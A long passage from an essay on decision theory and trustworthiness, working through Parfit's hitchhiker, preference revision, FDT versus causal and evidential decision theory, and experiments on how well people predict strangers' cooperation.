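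Like Danielson's reciprocal cooperators, these agents exploit people who cooperate unconditionally.

### Do the new values last?

MacIntosh objected to Gauthier that a disposition no longer serves a purpose once the other party has acted. The same seems true of the traveller's new preference, since he adopted it to get home and is now home. In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992), MacIntosh answers that an agent can acquire a preference for an instrumental reason without the preference itself being instrumental. The traveller now wants to pay for its own sake. He no longer has the old ranking, which would have given him reason to drop the new preference.

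Whether this works depends on exactly what he has come to want. Suppose that at his door he can take a pill that removes whatever makes him honest, and that taking it leaves him 3 worse off. One traveller dislikes feeling guilty, and guilt over a broken promise leaves him 15 worse off. Another wants his promises kept, and a broken promise is 15 worse for him whether or not he feels bad about it.

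| | Pay | Refuse | Take the pill and refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dislikes guilt** | 90 | 85 | 97 |
| **Wants his promises kept** | 90 | 85 | 82 |

The traveller who dislikes guilt takes the pill, because guilt was his only reason not to break his promise. The one who wants his promises kept doesn't take it, because it would lead him to break one.

One might object that the broken promise couldn't be a loss of 15 for him, because after taking the pill he would no longer mind it. This objection assumes that an outcome can matter to an agent now only if he will still care about it when it happens. MacIntosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, points out that on this assumption nobody could sensibly buy life insurance for their family's sake, since the dead have no preferences.

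The economist Robert Frank's account of honesty relies heavily on emotions. In the summary given by *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins 2012), guilt can keep people from cheating when a dispassionate calculation favours it. That may be good enough for humans, who can't easily switch guilt off. An agent who could edit his own feelings would need to want his promises kept or to think he *ought* to feel guilty when he breaks one.

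A selfish traveller might instead arrange for his change of values to expire. Suppose he will stop caring about promises at six in the morning and get home at seven. A driver who knows this won't stop. If she doesn't know, the plan may still fail, because until six the traveller sincerely wants his promise kept and can foresee that he will soon stop caring. That gives him a reason to cancel the expiry or hand over the money in the car. To profit from the plan, he would have to prevent himself from doing either, or forget that he had arranged the expiry.

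An expiry date on a value can be harmless if others know the date and no promise falls due after it. In the earlier series of exactly ten trips, a selfish traveller got no lifts. If he values keeping his word until after the eighth trip, he gets the first eight lifts, because he now pays to keep his word and not only to secure the next lift.

### Choosing a conscience

Economists have asked which values would do best if people could choose their values, or if successful values became more common. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, observes that a blush can embarrass a liar, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage when others need to trust you. In his model, tastes develop because they commit people to actions that will later look unattractive, and these tastes are very different from the ones standard economic models assume.

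Frank's argument in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* also explains why dishonest people survive. If every cheat were born with a D on his forehead, honest people would deal only with each other and cheats would die out. In reality, investigating everyone's character takes too much effort, so some cheats go undetected. The more effort it takes, the more cheats there are.

Werner Güth and Hartmut Kliemt used the indirect evolutionary approach to study similar questions in the trust game, where one player decides whether to trust and the other then decides whether to reward or exploit that trust. Players choose rationally by their own utilities, which include a loss like h. But the share of people with each value of h rises or falls with their *material* payoffs, which exclude h. Selection therefore changes people's behavior only by changing their preferences.

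The driver and the traveller play a trust game of this kind. Suppose that travellers with an h of 15 count as honest, and those with an h of zero as dishonest. The journey costs the driver 4, so she gains 6 from an honest passenger and loses 4 on a dishonest one. For a cost of 1, she can inspect a traveller and learn his type with certainty. If x is the share of honest travellers, her options are worth

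- never stopping: 0
- stopping for everyone: 6x − 4(1 − x) = 10x − 4
- inspecting, and stopping only for honest travellers: 6x − 1

Drivers do best by inspecting travellers when x, the share who are honest, is between 1/6 and 3/4. Honest travellers then get 90 and dishonest ones get nothing, so honesty spreads. Once more than three-quarters are honest, drivers do better by stopping for everybody without inspecting. Dishonest travellers then get 100 while honest ones get 90, so dishonesty spreads.

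The population settles where 75% of travellers are honest. At that point drivers do equally well whether they inspect or not, with an expected gain of 3.5. Honest and dishonest travellers must also do equally well. If y is the share of drivers who inspect, honest travellers get 90 and dishonest ones 100(1 − y), so y must be 10%. Raising the cost of inspection lowers the share of honest travellers.

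| Cost of inspection | Share of honest travellers needed before inspection pays | Share of honest travellers in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 17% | 75% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |

If inspection costs more than 2.4, drivers never gain by inspecting. Dishonest travellers then do better than honest ones while drivers still pick travellers up, and drivers stop doing so once fewer than 40% of travellers are honest. Honesty also fails to spread if too few travellers are honest at the start. If inspection costs 1 and fewer than a sixth of travellers are honest, drivers pick nobody up, so honest travellers gain nothing from their honesty.

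The loss a cheat inflicts also matters. If a dishonest passenger made the driver lose 8 instead of 4, an inspection costing 1 would be worthwhile until 87.5% of travellers were honest. This fits Frank's later argument, described in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, that the more damage cheats do, the more investment in scrutiny will evolve.

A causal agent gains nothing by acquiring a conscience at equilibrium, because honest and dishonest travellers both expect 90. He gains only if more than 10% of drivers inspect. If keeping his word cost 50 instead of 10, he would gain only if more than half of them inspected.

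All of this also requires that inspection can succeed. The economist Ken Binmore (2006) is weary of the claim that people reliably signal their strategic dispositions through involuntary facial expressions, which he traces back through Frank to Gauthier. (Experiments on how well people detect trustworthiness bear on this.)

### Can one want something because wanting it pays?

The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle casts doubt on whether the traveller could change his values at all. Someone offers you a million dollars if you intend tonight to drink a poison tomorrow that will make you sick for a while. You can win the money without drinking, and by tomorrow you will know whether you have won it. You would then have nothing to gain by drinking, and since you can foresee this, it is hard to see how you could form the intention.

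MacIntosh thinks you should come to *want* to drink the poison, and then drink it. The usual reasons for wanting something concern the thing itself: it is good, it resembles things you like, or it leads to them. MacIntosh adds another reason, which is that wanting it may lead to something you already want. His critics reply that this is a reason to want to want the poison, which is a different attitude. You could be convinced that the desire would be worth a million dollars and still feel only disgust at the poison.

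MacIntosh maintains that in such cases an ideally rational agent's preferences would change directly, just as his beliefs change when he sees new evidence. That is difficult to accept, because evidence for a belief bears on whether the belief is true, whereas the million dollars has no bearing on whether the poison is worth drinking. MacIntosh also gives a more modest answer, that even if the change can't happen directly, an agent may be able to bring it about by taking a pill, undergoing conditioning or hypnotherapy, or spending time with the right people. If the driver is right 99% of the time, becoming trustworthy gains the traveller 88.1 on average, so any method that costs less than that is worth using, provided it works before the driver looks at him.

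Another question is whether people's basic wants ever change, or whether people only learn new facts about how to get what they always wanted. Strohmaier and Messerli argue in *Preference Change* (2023) that fundamental preferences sometimes change, although decision theory assumed for most of its history that they were fixed. MacIntosh gives the example of a teenager who wants acceptance and learns that others will accept him only if he stops caring about their approval.

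A general concern for keeping one's word also makes the toxin puzzle easier. Someone who minds breaking a promise more than a day of nausea could promise a friend that he would drink the toxin, unless the offer ruled this out. He would then have a reason to drink it tomorrow, so he could sincerely intend to tonight. He wouldn't need to acquire a desire for the toxin itself, or a new desire for each new driver.

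Kavka worried instead that an agent who arranges to acquire such preferences is arranging his own corruption. MacIntosh agrees that this is corruption if the agent only acquires an urge to act against his preferences, or adds a desire that conflicts with the rest. But if all his preferences change together, so that they remain consistent, MacIntosh sees no standard by which they are corrupt, because the only candidate is the agent's earlier preferences, which recommended the change.

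### Does the altered agent still serve the original aims?

MacIntosh tests his view with a story in which you want as many of my marbles as you can get, and I am tired of guarding them. I offer you five if you come to want exactly five, so that you will have no reason to steal more. Otherwise you get none. Five is better than none by your present standards, so you should change, and once you have changed, five will also satisfy you.

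In a second version, I offer you five marbles only if you come to hate marbles. If you change, you will have five marbles you wish you didn't have. MacIntosh thinks you should still change, because you have to choose by your current preferences, which are only for more marbles. He rejects the idea that you must also satisfy the preferences you foresee having. If you now prefer films to a house and will later prefer the reverse, you can't treat both rankings as your own when you decide how to spend your money.

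Some readers will think this argument goes too far, because a man who knowingly makes himself miserable has made a mistake. The traveller's case doesn't depend on whether they are right, because it is more like the first version. He ends up with 90 instead of 0 as measured by his old values, and with his new values he is glad to have kept his word.

A more radical objection is that an agent is identical to his current preferences. The man who gets home would then be someone else, and the traveller in the desert would have gained nothing. MacIntosh replies that a person can survive a change of preferences if the new ones developed rationally from the old, rather than from brainwashing or injury. Otherwise nobody could improve his own character and survive to benefit from it.

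Serving the original aims also means changing them no more than necessary. MacIntosh calls this the "minimum mutilation required". The man who drinks the toxin should come to accept only the nausea that he was paid to intend, not to love nausea in general. A country that has to threaten retaliation should come to prefer it only against attackers whom that preference could have deterred.

When applied to promises, this advice creates a difficulty that MacIntosh does not discuss. The smallest change that would serve the traveller is to care about promises only to drivers who would otherwise have left him behind. But once he reaches his door, he might convince himself that this driver was kind and would have stopped anyway. When the driver reads his face, she has to worry that he will use this excuse to break his promise. She may also find such a narrow concern harder to recognize than plain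 honesty. The change that least damages his original aims may therefore earn him less trust than a broader one.

### Promises that become ruinous

Parfit's threat-ignorer refused to give up a coconut and died as a result. A traveller who wanted above all to keep his word would be in similar danger. MacIntosh accepts such consequences for deterrence, where his agent retaliates after an attack even though this only adds to the harm.

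A finite h avoids most of this. Suppose paying usually costs the traveller 10, but on one trip in a hundred an emergency at home raises the cost to 1,000. With an h of 15, he pays on the other 99 trips and breaks his word in the emergency. He expects 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 100 = 90.1 by his original values. With an h of 1,500, he always pays and expects 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × (−900) = 80.1.

The driver would stop for either man. After subtracting 4 for the trip, she expects 5.9 from the man who makes an exception and 6 from the man who doesn't.

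He can also pay the driver and still give up the coconut, which none of Gauthier's rules allowed in every case. At his door he compares 10 with his concern for his word. On the island he compares his life with his pride in ignoring threats, and he can value that pride quite highly but his life more. As Gauthier warned, people will look for exceptions, and a threatener who knows how much he values his pride can threaten something worse. But promises are different, because the driver gains nothing by making it ruinous for him to pay her.

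### Values for sale

An agent who will change his values for a good enough reward may attract people who offer to reward him for adopting values that suit them. Suppose a shopkeeper pays 50 to anyone who comes to love his clocks, and those who do then spend 60 on them. A selfish agent who foresees this declines the offer, because he counts the 60 as a cost, just as the traveller counts the fare.

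He is easier to exploit if he doesn't foresee what comes next. In another version of the marbles story, someone gives him five marbles for coming to hate marbles, then offers to take them away for a fee. Since he now hates them, he pays. Each decision was rational by the preferences he had when he made it, but he ends up with less money and no marbles, which is worse by his original preferences.

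The traveller could protect himself by strongly preferring to keep the preferences he has. MacIntosh points out that this may make it no longer worth making a change that would otherwise have benefited him. If the traveller already has this preference at midnight, he may be unwilling to start caring about promises, and so remain in the desert. He would do better to change once, acquiring both a concern for promises and a wish to resist further changes.

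The driver would welcome that wish, because a third person might bribe the passenger on the way home. If the passenger's h is 15 and the fare is 10, a bribe of just over 5 is enough to make him break his promise. The briber could pay him either to withhold the fare or to stop caring about promises. The passenger knows that both would lead to a broken promise, so he counts the same loss of 15 either way. He is safe from bribery only if his h is greater than the fare plus the largest likely bribe.

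## Do observers respond to its values or to its way of deciding?

A traveller will pay the driver once he is home if he follows a suitable rule or cares enough about keeping his word. But the driver decides whether to take him before he pays. She judges him by his face, his voice and what he says, so changing himself gets him a ride only if it changes some of these. If these signs reveal what he will do, he can change either his decision theory or his values. If they instead reveal what he cares about, adopting a new decision theory could make him perfectly reliable without getting him a ride.

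### Soares on leaked information

In *Newcomblike problems are the norm* (2014), Nate Soares, who later set out FDT with Yudkowsky, argued that people face problems like Newcomb's all the time. They form first impressions almost instantly, read fleeting facial expressions that nobody can fully control, and get to know someone before hiring them or sharing a flat with them. This gives them information about how the other person makes decisions, and they act on it.

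Soares thinks that observers' impressions only need to correlate with the truth to cause trouble for CDT, even though they are often wrong, as when a con man seems honest or a shy person seems shifty. A causal agent reasons that, whatever impression he has already made, he now does better by being mean. Because he reasons this way, he tends to make a bad impression, so other people save their best offers for someone else.

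Soares concludes that nobody can reliably signal trustworthiness without being trustworthy. He knows at least two people who can't hold down a job and blame bad luck. Both believe that every unreliable thing they do is the best option available, but neither can seem reliable while acting unreliably. Soares thinks both would benefit from becoming trustworthy.

His worked example is a job interview. The interviewer sees either a confident candidate or a shy one, and the candidate then acts either boldly or timidly.

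| | He looks confident | He looks shy |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts boldly** | $100,000 | −$10 |
| **Acts timidly** | $100,000 | $0 |

The −$10 represents the embarrassment of having the interviewer laugh at him. Once he has made his first impression, acting timidly is never worse than acting boldly, and it is $10 better if he looks shy. But Soares stipulates that a candidate looks shy if he knows he will be timid and confident if he knows he will be bold. A candidate who reasons causally during the interview therefore looks shy and gets nothing, while one who committed beforehand to acting boldly gets the job.

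Soares grants that a causal agent who saw the interview coming would make this commitment, but he adds that the agent would then no longer be using causal reasoning in the interview. He expects a sufficiently intelligent artificial system to rewrite itself for the same reason.

### The objection

The post originally stated that a problem is Newcomblike whenever knowledge of an agent's decision leaks out, even if that knowledge only correlates with what he eventually does. A LessWrong commenter, dankane, replied that this was far too general (*All of dankane's Comments + Replies*). The argument requires that the signs other people pick up would change if the agent changed his disposition, and a correlation between the two is not enough.

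Soares agreed, provided that the agent would have leaked different information if he had been going to act differently.

This repairs the definition, but it doesn't establish that the signs people give off actually meet the condition. According to dankane, the post contained no real argument on that point. The commenter suggested that people might instead judge each other through two separate causal chains:

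- my values → things I say → other people's perceptions of me
- my values → my acts

A person who values trustworthiness won't talk much about hating to be a sucker, at least when avoiding being one would mean breaking his word. His listeners notice this and trust him. He also keeps his word because he values doing so. Other people's trust and his good conduct therefore go together, although neither causes the other.

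A person who doesn't value trustworthiness talks differently from someone who does, and his listeners distrust him. If he changes only his acts, he still talks the same way and is still distrusted. So dankane concludes that a causal agent who can modify himself should change his values. A decision theory that makes him act trustworthily won't help if he doesn't care about trustworthiness for its own sake.

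The interview has the same result. On dankane's account, a candidate looks confident or shy depending on how much he minds people laughing at him. If he doesn't mind, he may as well be bold. If he does, he already looks shy, so committing himself to be bold would take him from $0 to −$10. He would get the job if he stopped minding ridicule.

Some of Soares's own evidence fits this model fairly well. He mentions that his two unreliable acquaintances brush off the idea of "becoming a sucker", and such talk would reveal their values. He also explains that most people do well in Newcomblike situations because they care about being nice, partly for the sake of their reputations, and have a sense of honour and fairness that alters the payoffs. These people have different values from a selfish causal agent, but the explanation doesn't require them to have a different decision theory.

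### The smoking lesion

In dankane's view, this structure closely resembles the smoking lesion problem, which philosophers use as an objection to evidential decision theory. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is harmless, but a lesion (a gene in some other versions) leads people to smoke and separately gives them cancer.

Suppose half of all people have the gene, everyone with it gets cancer, and nobody else does. Smokers make up 90% of people with the gene and 10% of people without it. The agent values smoking at 10 and cancer at −1,000.

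An evidential agent reasons that if he smokes, he has a 90% chance of having the gene, so smoking is worth 10 − 900 = −890. If he abstains, the chance is 10%, so abstaining is worth −100. He therefore abstains. A causal agent compares 10 − 1,000g for smoking with −1,000g for abstaining, where g is the probability that he has the gene. Smoking is better by 10 whatever g is, so he smokes.

In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, which discusses the philosopher Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz remarks that almost everyone thinks abstaining is wrong here, although opinion about Newcomb's problem is divided. Newcomb's predictor would have filled the box differently if the agent's reasoning were going to lead him to a different choice, but the gene would have been there however he reasoned.

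In the two-chain model, selfish values correspond to the gene. They cause a traveller to break promises, and they separately cause drivers to leave him behind. If he stays selfish but forces himself to pay, he is like a carrier who quits smoking, because he gives up something he wanted without improving his prospects. He would do better to change what he cares about, just as the carrier would do better to have the gene removed, if a doctor could do that in time.

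### What each change is worth

In the earlier example, drivers stop for 90% of the travellers who look trustworthy and 20% of those who don't. If a lift is worth 100 and the fare is 10, a selfish causal traveller can expect 20 and an honest one 81.

If appearances depend only on values, a selfish traveller who adopts a rule of always paying still looks untrustworthy. Drivers stop for him 20% of the time, and now he pays them, so he can expect 0.2 × 90 = 18, slightly less than before. If he instead comes to care about keeping his word, he looks trustworthy and can expect 81.

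If appearances depend only on whether he is disposed to pay, it doesn't matter why he would pay. Either change gives him 81.

Real appearances probably depend on both. Let w be the share of the difference in trust that comes from the disposition to pay, with the rest coming from values. A selfish traveller who always pays then gets a lift with probability 0.2 + 0.7w, and his expected payoff is

(0.2 + 0.7w) × 90 = 18 + 63w

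This is more than 20 if w is greater than 2/63, or about 0.03. If keeping his word costs 50, his payoff is 10 + 35w, which is more than 20 only if w is greater than about 0.29.

| Share of trust that follows the disposition (w) | Always pays but stays selfish, cost 10 | Always pays but stays selfish, cost 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 24.3 | 13.5 |
| 0.25 | 33.8 | 18.8 |
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 27.5 |
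| 0.75 | 65.3 | 36.3 |
| 1 | 81 | 45 |

An unmodified traveller gets 20 in every row. A traveller who cares enough about keeping his word to pay gets 81 when the cost is 10 and 45 when it is 50.

So when keeping a promise costs little, a new rule fails to help only if drivers take almost no notice of the disposition itself. But a new rule may help far less than new values would. With w at 0.1 and a cost of 10, changing the rule gains the traveller about 4, while changing his values gains him 61. In general, new values are worth 63(1 − w) more to him, so he should prefer them unless acquiring them is worse for him than acquiring the new rule by at least that much. It might be worse because he would act on the new values in other situations too, including ones where he could have cheated without risk.

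A driver who leaves a reliable man behind also loses by it. She might do so because nearly everyone who ever paid her cared about paying, so she learned to look for people who care, which works for most passengers. If more of the selfish-looking ones began to pay, she would eventually notice. If the journey costs her 4, as before, she would gain by picking up all of them once more than 40% paid. But if she couldn't tell who followed the new rule, she would give lifts to ordinary cheats as well.

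### Would an FDT agent pay?

The selfish traveller who always pays isn't following FDT, which recommends paying only if the driver's decision depends on the output of his decision procedure. If she goes only by signs of his values, her decision doesn't depend on that output. Let *s* be the probability that she stops. Paying then has an expected value of 90*s* and refusing has an expected value of 100*s*, so FDT recommends refusing.

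An FDT traveller therefore avoids the small loss from always paying. He gets 20, as a causal traveller does, and misses the other 61 for the same reason. Under both theories, he should change his values before the driver looks at him if he can, because that would raise the probability of a lift from 0.2 to 0.9.

It also matters how the driver uses what she learns about his values. If she knew that he followed FDT and predicted his conduct from his wants, as Hume's farmer does, she would be working through his decision procedure. Her decision would then depend on its output, so he would pay. If she instead assumed that selfish people always reason causally, she would predict a refusal regardless of what he was going to do, so under FDT he would refuse.

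In the mixed case, FDT recommends paying whenever w is above the thresholds already given. This means that being someone who pays must raise the passenger's chance of a lift by more than 2.2 percentage points if the fare is 10, and by more than 20 points if it is 50. A driver can therefore count on an FDT passenger to pay only if he thinks she is a good enough judge of what he will do. She has a reason to prefer a passenger who cares about keeping his word, because he pays even if he thinks she is a poor judge.

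It also means that a driver's distrust can be self-fulfilling, because it can cause the behavior she expects. Suppose she refuses to pick up anyone with selfish values. If she picks up an FDT agent with such values by mistake, he won't pay her, because his choice doesn't affect her decision.

A supporter of FDT could object that this problem is unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because the driver doesn't respond to what the traveller does or would do. A LessWrong post, *algorithm dependent problems with self modification*, gives a name to a wider class of problems that includes such cases. In its example, an agent's mother offers to buy lunch if the agent will come to find eating animals repulsive, and she can tell when the agent is lying. She rewards a change in values, and merely ordering a salad wouldn't satisfy her. The post treats such offers as unlikely among people, because we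 find it hard to alter ourselves and others find it hard to check that we have done so. (It adds that AI systems could meet both conditions.)

That seems right about people who set out to buy a change of values, but the driver only responds to whatever values she thinks the traveller has. She needs to judge them only a little better than chance. Someone choosing a babysitter or a business partner does much the same. The traveller has to get home whether or not the problem is fair, and if responding to perceived values makes a problem unfair, many ordinary problems are unfair too.

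### Truthful promises

The two-chain model leaves out one way a reliable man can earn trust, which is to say truthfully that he will pay. Parfit's traveller gives himself away when he lies. But if he knows that his rule of choice will make him pay, he can promise to pay without lying, so he doesn't blush, however little he cares about promises.

In the original hitchhiker case, w is close to 1, and changing the rule works as well as changing the values. An FDT traveller would pay this driver, because the answer he could truthfully give her depended on whether he would pay. The objection applies to drivers who judge by general impressions or make up their minds before asking anything. If half the drivers question a traveller before deciding and the other half drive past anyone whose manner they dislike, w is about 0.5, and the selfish man who always pays can expect 49.5.

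To convince the driver that he will pay, the hitchhiker has to be sure of it himself. If he changed his decision theory recently, he may doubt that the change will last until he gets home, and the driver may mistake his doubt for deceit. She may also ask whether he cares about keeping his word. He would be lying if he said yes. If he says no, he has to persuade her that a theory of rational choice will make him pay even though he would rather keep the money. A driver who can detect every lie doesn't need that explanation, but an ordinary driver might reasonably find it alarming.

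### Imitating the signs

If people judge values by speech, a selfish agent could simply learn to talk as honest people do. This would break the link between his values and what he says. The possibility is one that dankane allows, since some spies pass as loyal for years. But the commenter gives three reasons why it may not happen often:

- Keeping up a façade all the time is exhausting.
- Lying consistently takes a lot of thought, because every new statement has to fit with the earlier ones.
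- The right way to do it is to work out what someone with honest values would say, and a person who does this for long enough may end up with those values.

He can weigh the first two against his gains. Suppose an excellent imitator gets lifts as often as an honest man does, 90% of the time, and never pays. He can expect 90 minus whatever he loses by imitating, against 81 for the honest man, so imitation is worthwhile only if he loses less than 9 per encounter. If he is slightly less convincing and gets a lift 85% of the time, he has to lose less than 4. With a fare of 50, however, an excellent imitator would do better than the honest man even if he lost as much as 44 through the effort.

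A rule of always paying doesn't help the imitator either, as long as drivers go by signs of values, because once he has produced the right signs, paying just costs him the fare.

The third reason would make imitation a slow way of changing one's values. People often advise the shy to act confident until they feel confident. Similarly, a selfish man who spent years asking himself what an honest person would say might stop wanting to cheat, and he would then have the values he meant to fake.

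Some signs aren't speech, and an agent may have no control over them. In another exchange, dankane asks whether people can tell what someone is planning because they can read his mind, or because he has emotional responses that he can't suppress. The example is a man who would bring down his plane if he got the chance. Airport security can tell, so they won't let him board. Suppose he now sincerely resolves never to attack a plane, but still hates his fellow passengers as much as before. His resolution gets him on board if the guards respond to the nervousness of a man about to commit a crime, but not if they respond to his hatred.

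### The tickle defence

Defenders of evidential decision theory answer the smoking lesion with the tickle defence. The gene presumably leads people to smoke by giving them an urge (the "tickle"), and the agent can feel whether he has it. Suppose he does, and so puts his chance of having the gene at 90%. His choice to smoke or abstain is no further evidence about the gene, so the chance stays at 90% either way, and smoking is worth 10 more than abstaining. If he feels no urge and puts the chance at 10%, smoking is again worth 10 more. Evidential decision theory therefore, like CDT, recommends that he smoke if he would like to.

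In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni applies this defence to leaked information. Across the population, people who cheat may well have given themselves away beforehand. But an agent deciding whether to cheat already knows a good deal about how trustworthy he is, so his decision may give him no further evidence about what his face showed. DiGiovanni therefore doubts that most of the everyday examples are Newcomblike.

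The hitchhiker case shows how an agent's knowledge of his own values can change his choice. Suppose a driver decides whether to take a hitchhiker by looking for signs of his values, and won't reveal her decision until the day of the trip. Suppose also that nearly everyone who decides to pay her is honest. An evidential agent who knew nothing of his own values would treat a decision to pay as evidence that he was honest, and so that she had probably agreed to take him. His expected payoff would be 81 for paying and 20 for refusing, so he would pay. If he knew that he was selfish, the expected payoff would be 18 for paying and 20 for refusing, so he would refuse.

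Schwarz questions whether a rational agent must have this kind of self-knowledge. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility given its actual beliefs and desires. An agent could do this reliably while knowing nothing about them, and many popular psychological theories suggest that unknown desires drive some of our acts.

Schwarz shows the effect with a version of the smoking lesion in which the gene causes a desire to smoke so overwhelming that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than do neither. You don't have the gene, but you don't know this, and you would slightly prefer to smoke. Everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining would make you confident that you don't have it. You should therefore abstain according to evidential decision theory, but smoke according to CDT.

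DiGiovanni's claim about introspection is modest. A job candidate doesn't know all the causes of his decision, but he probably knows enough to remove any correlation strong enough to affect what he should do. The case for changing values doesn't depend on who is right. A selfish traveller who doesn't know his own values may be glad to find himself deciding to pay, but if the driver responded to the traveller's values, the traveller can still expect only 18.

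The tickle defence is weaker when the driver responds to the decision itself. If she predicts the traveller's decision by following his reasoning, he may know that he is selfish and still not know what she predicted.

DiGiovanni also suggests that the telltale expression may come from seriously considering an antisocial act. It would then reveal what the agent is thinking at the time, rather than his values or his disposition to pay. A selfish traveller who could put off thinking about the fare until he got home would look innocent, get his lift, and keep his money. A traveller who compared 100 with 90 in the desert and then resolved to pay might lose the lift because he had considered cheating. A causal agent could handle this without a new theory, since he has some control over his thoughts and they cause his expression.

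DiGiovanni treats a poker face as an ordinary case of causing others to see what you want them to see. A commenter replied that a player can try hard to think like someone who won't fold, but that this isn't quite the same as being someone who won't fold. DiGiovanni answered that being that kind of person is a habit one builds up over time, and that the habit affects how others react. This seems right, but a habit of keeping promises could come from a new decision rule or from new values, and the exchange doesn't settle which of the two others would notice.

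DiGiovanni and Soares agree about what the candidate should do in the job interview but describe it differently. For DiGiovanni, resolving to be bold causes the candidate to look confident and removes the option of being timid, so he never has to choose against CDT in the interview. A candidate who didn't resolve beforehand and looks shy can't undo the bad impression by suddenly acting boldly. An agent gains by being someone whom others treat well once they have observed him, not by doing things that would have helped only if he could have influenced those observers. The selfish traveller makes this mistake if he always pays a driver who judges travellers by their values.

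### Can anyone tell values from a decision rule?

All of this assumes that an agent's values are distinct from his way of deciding. The LessWrong post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* casts doubt on whether an observer could tell them apart. In its version of the hitchhiker, a perfect predictor called Omega rescues a dying traveller only if he will pay it one cent afterwards. A traveller who survives and pays might value Omega's getting the cent more than keeping it himself, or he might care only about himself but have a decision theory that lets him survive situations like this one.

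The post calls these theories "observationally equivalent". It prefers the decision-theory explanation, which needs fewer assumptions because it doesn't require the survivor to care about Omega. It offers the same two explanations for parental care. Parents might value their children's welfare, or they might value only their own and have a decision theory that natural selection has filtered, because parents who didn't look after their children left few descendants. The author insists that this isn't meant as a cynical view of parents.

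A commenter under the post preferred the opposite explanation, that natural selection left people with roughly standard decision theory and changed what they want. It made them dislike breaking promises and gave them body language that makes them bad liars. The hitchhiker promises to pay, the driver judges from his body language that he probably means it, and the hitchhiker pays because breaking his promise would be worse for him than losing the money. Likewise, parents look after their children because they care about them.

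The appeal to simplicity isn't very convincing. A dislike of breaking promises is no more complicated than a new theory of rational choice, and it doesn't require anyone to care about Omega. The two explanations also predict different behavior in other cases. Suppose a driver gives lifts to everybody without trying to predict whether they will pay. A man who cares about his word pays her as he promised, but an FDT agent who cares only about the rescue and the money doesn't, because she would have stopped whether or not he was going to pay. Anyone who had watched both men deal with such drivers could tell them apart.

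An agent could close this gap by adopting a broader rule, which is to always do what a person who minded breaking his word would do. He would then pay careless drivers, refuse bribes, and talk about promises as honest people do. No one could tell from his choices that he differed from someone with honest values. Ahmed, as Schwarz reports, invites readers to treat an agent's beliefs and desires as nothing more than a pattern in his preferences. On that view, a man who followed the broader rule without exception would have acquired honest values.

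The choice between changing his values and changing his rule would then matter only for signs that he doesn't choose, such as a blush, a tone of voice or a passing expression. A driver who goes by these might be able to distinguish a man who feels something about his promise from one who is only following a rule, depending on how the agent is made. Some agents might blush because they know that what they are saying is false, and a reliable man would never do so. But if the blush comes from indifference to the person he is talking to, an indifferent man would blush even if he was going to pay.

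## What do people detect when they judge one another trustworthy?

Psychologists and economists have measured how well people can tell which strangers will cooperate and studied which signs make people more willing to trust.

### Predicting a stranger's choice

Robert Frank's theory of honest emotions requires people to be at least partly readable. He tested this with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). They put 99 people into groups of three to talk for half an hour. Everyone knew they would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. Two cooperators got $2 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $3 while the partner got nothing. The participants also predicted each other's choices, and their 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

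Anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem cooperative during the conversation, so this is a fairer test than one where nobody has anything to hide. Defectors also had little to fear afterwards. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) report in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* that they paid each player a single sum combining the results of both games with a random amount, so nobody could work out who had defected.

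*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three similar experiments and pools their results with those of the original study and two other replications. The six studies include about 700 people and nearly 1,400 predictions. The odds of predicting cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who cooperated as for partners who defected, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Guessing would give a ratio of 1.

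One of the new experiments gave a ratio of 4.0, but another gave 0.9, which is no evidence of accuracy. Sparks and colleagues note that the experiment with the 0.9 ratio used the largest groups, so its participants had less chance to study each partner. The researchers left out anyone who openly promised to defect, since partners always believed such promises.

### What that accuracy is worth

Becoming trustworthy pays when C/B < 1 − q/p, where others trust a trustworthy agent with probability p and an untrustworthy one with probability q. An odds ratio R gives p for any value of q, because p/(1 − p) = R × q/(1 − q). Substituting this into the break-even condition gives

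C/B < (1 − q)(1 − 1/R)

With R at 2.19, the second factor is about 0.54.

| Chance that others trust an untrustworthy agent (q) | Chance that they trust a trustworthy one (p) | Becoming trustworthy pays if keeping the promise costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 43% of the benefit |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 27% |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 5% |

The hitchhiker's fare is 10% of the value of his rescue, so he should become trustworthy unless drivers already stop for more than about 82% of cheats. If the fare were 50%, he should become trustworthy only if they stopped for fewer than 8%. These thresholds are imprecise. If drivers stop for half of cheats (q = 0.5), the confidence interval for the highest fare worth paying runs from 13% to 36% of the value of the rescue.

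These figures assume that people trust anyone they predict will cooperate. Sparks and colleagues found that people predicted cooperation too often, which would raise q and make honesty less profitable. The calculation also assumes that an agent who becomes trustworthy will look like people who already were. None of the six experiments tested this, because nobody in them changed from untrustworthy to trustworthy.

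### Faces and small talk

*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports an experiment that varied how much two strangers could learn about each other before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The analysis covers 276 people in Amsterdam. Some pairs met only after choosing, some first sat together in silence for ten seconds, and some first talked for two minutes. Half of the talking groups could say anything, and the rest could not say anything that might turn out to be a lie, including promises. Each person then estimated the probability that the partner had cooperated.

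| Before choosing | Share who cooperated | Average estimate for cooperators minus average for defectors |
|---|---|---|
| No meeting | 21% | 6 points |
| Ten seconds of silence | 24% | 2 points |
| Two minutes of talk, no promises | 43% | 16 points |
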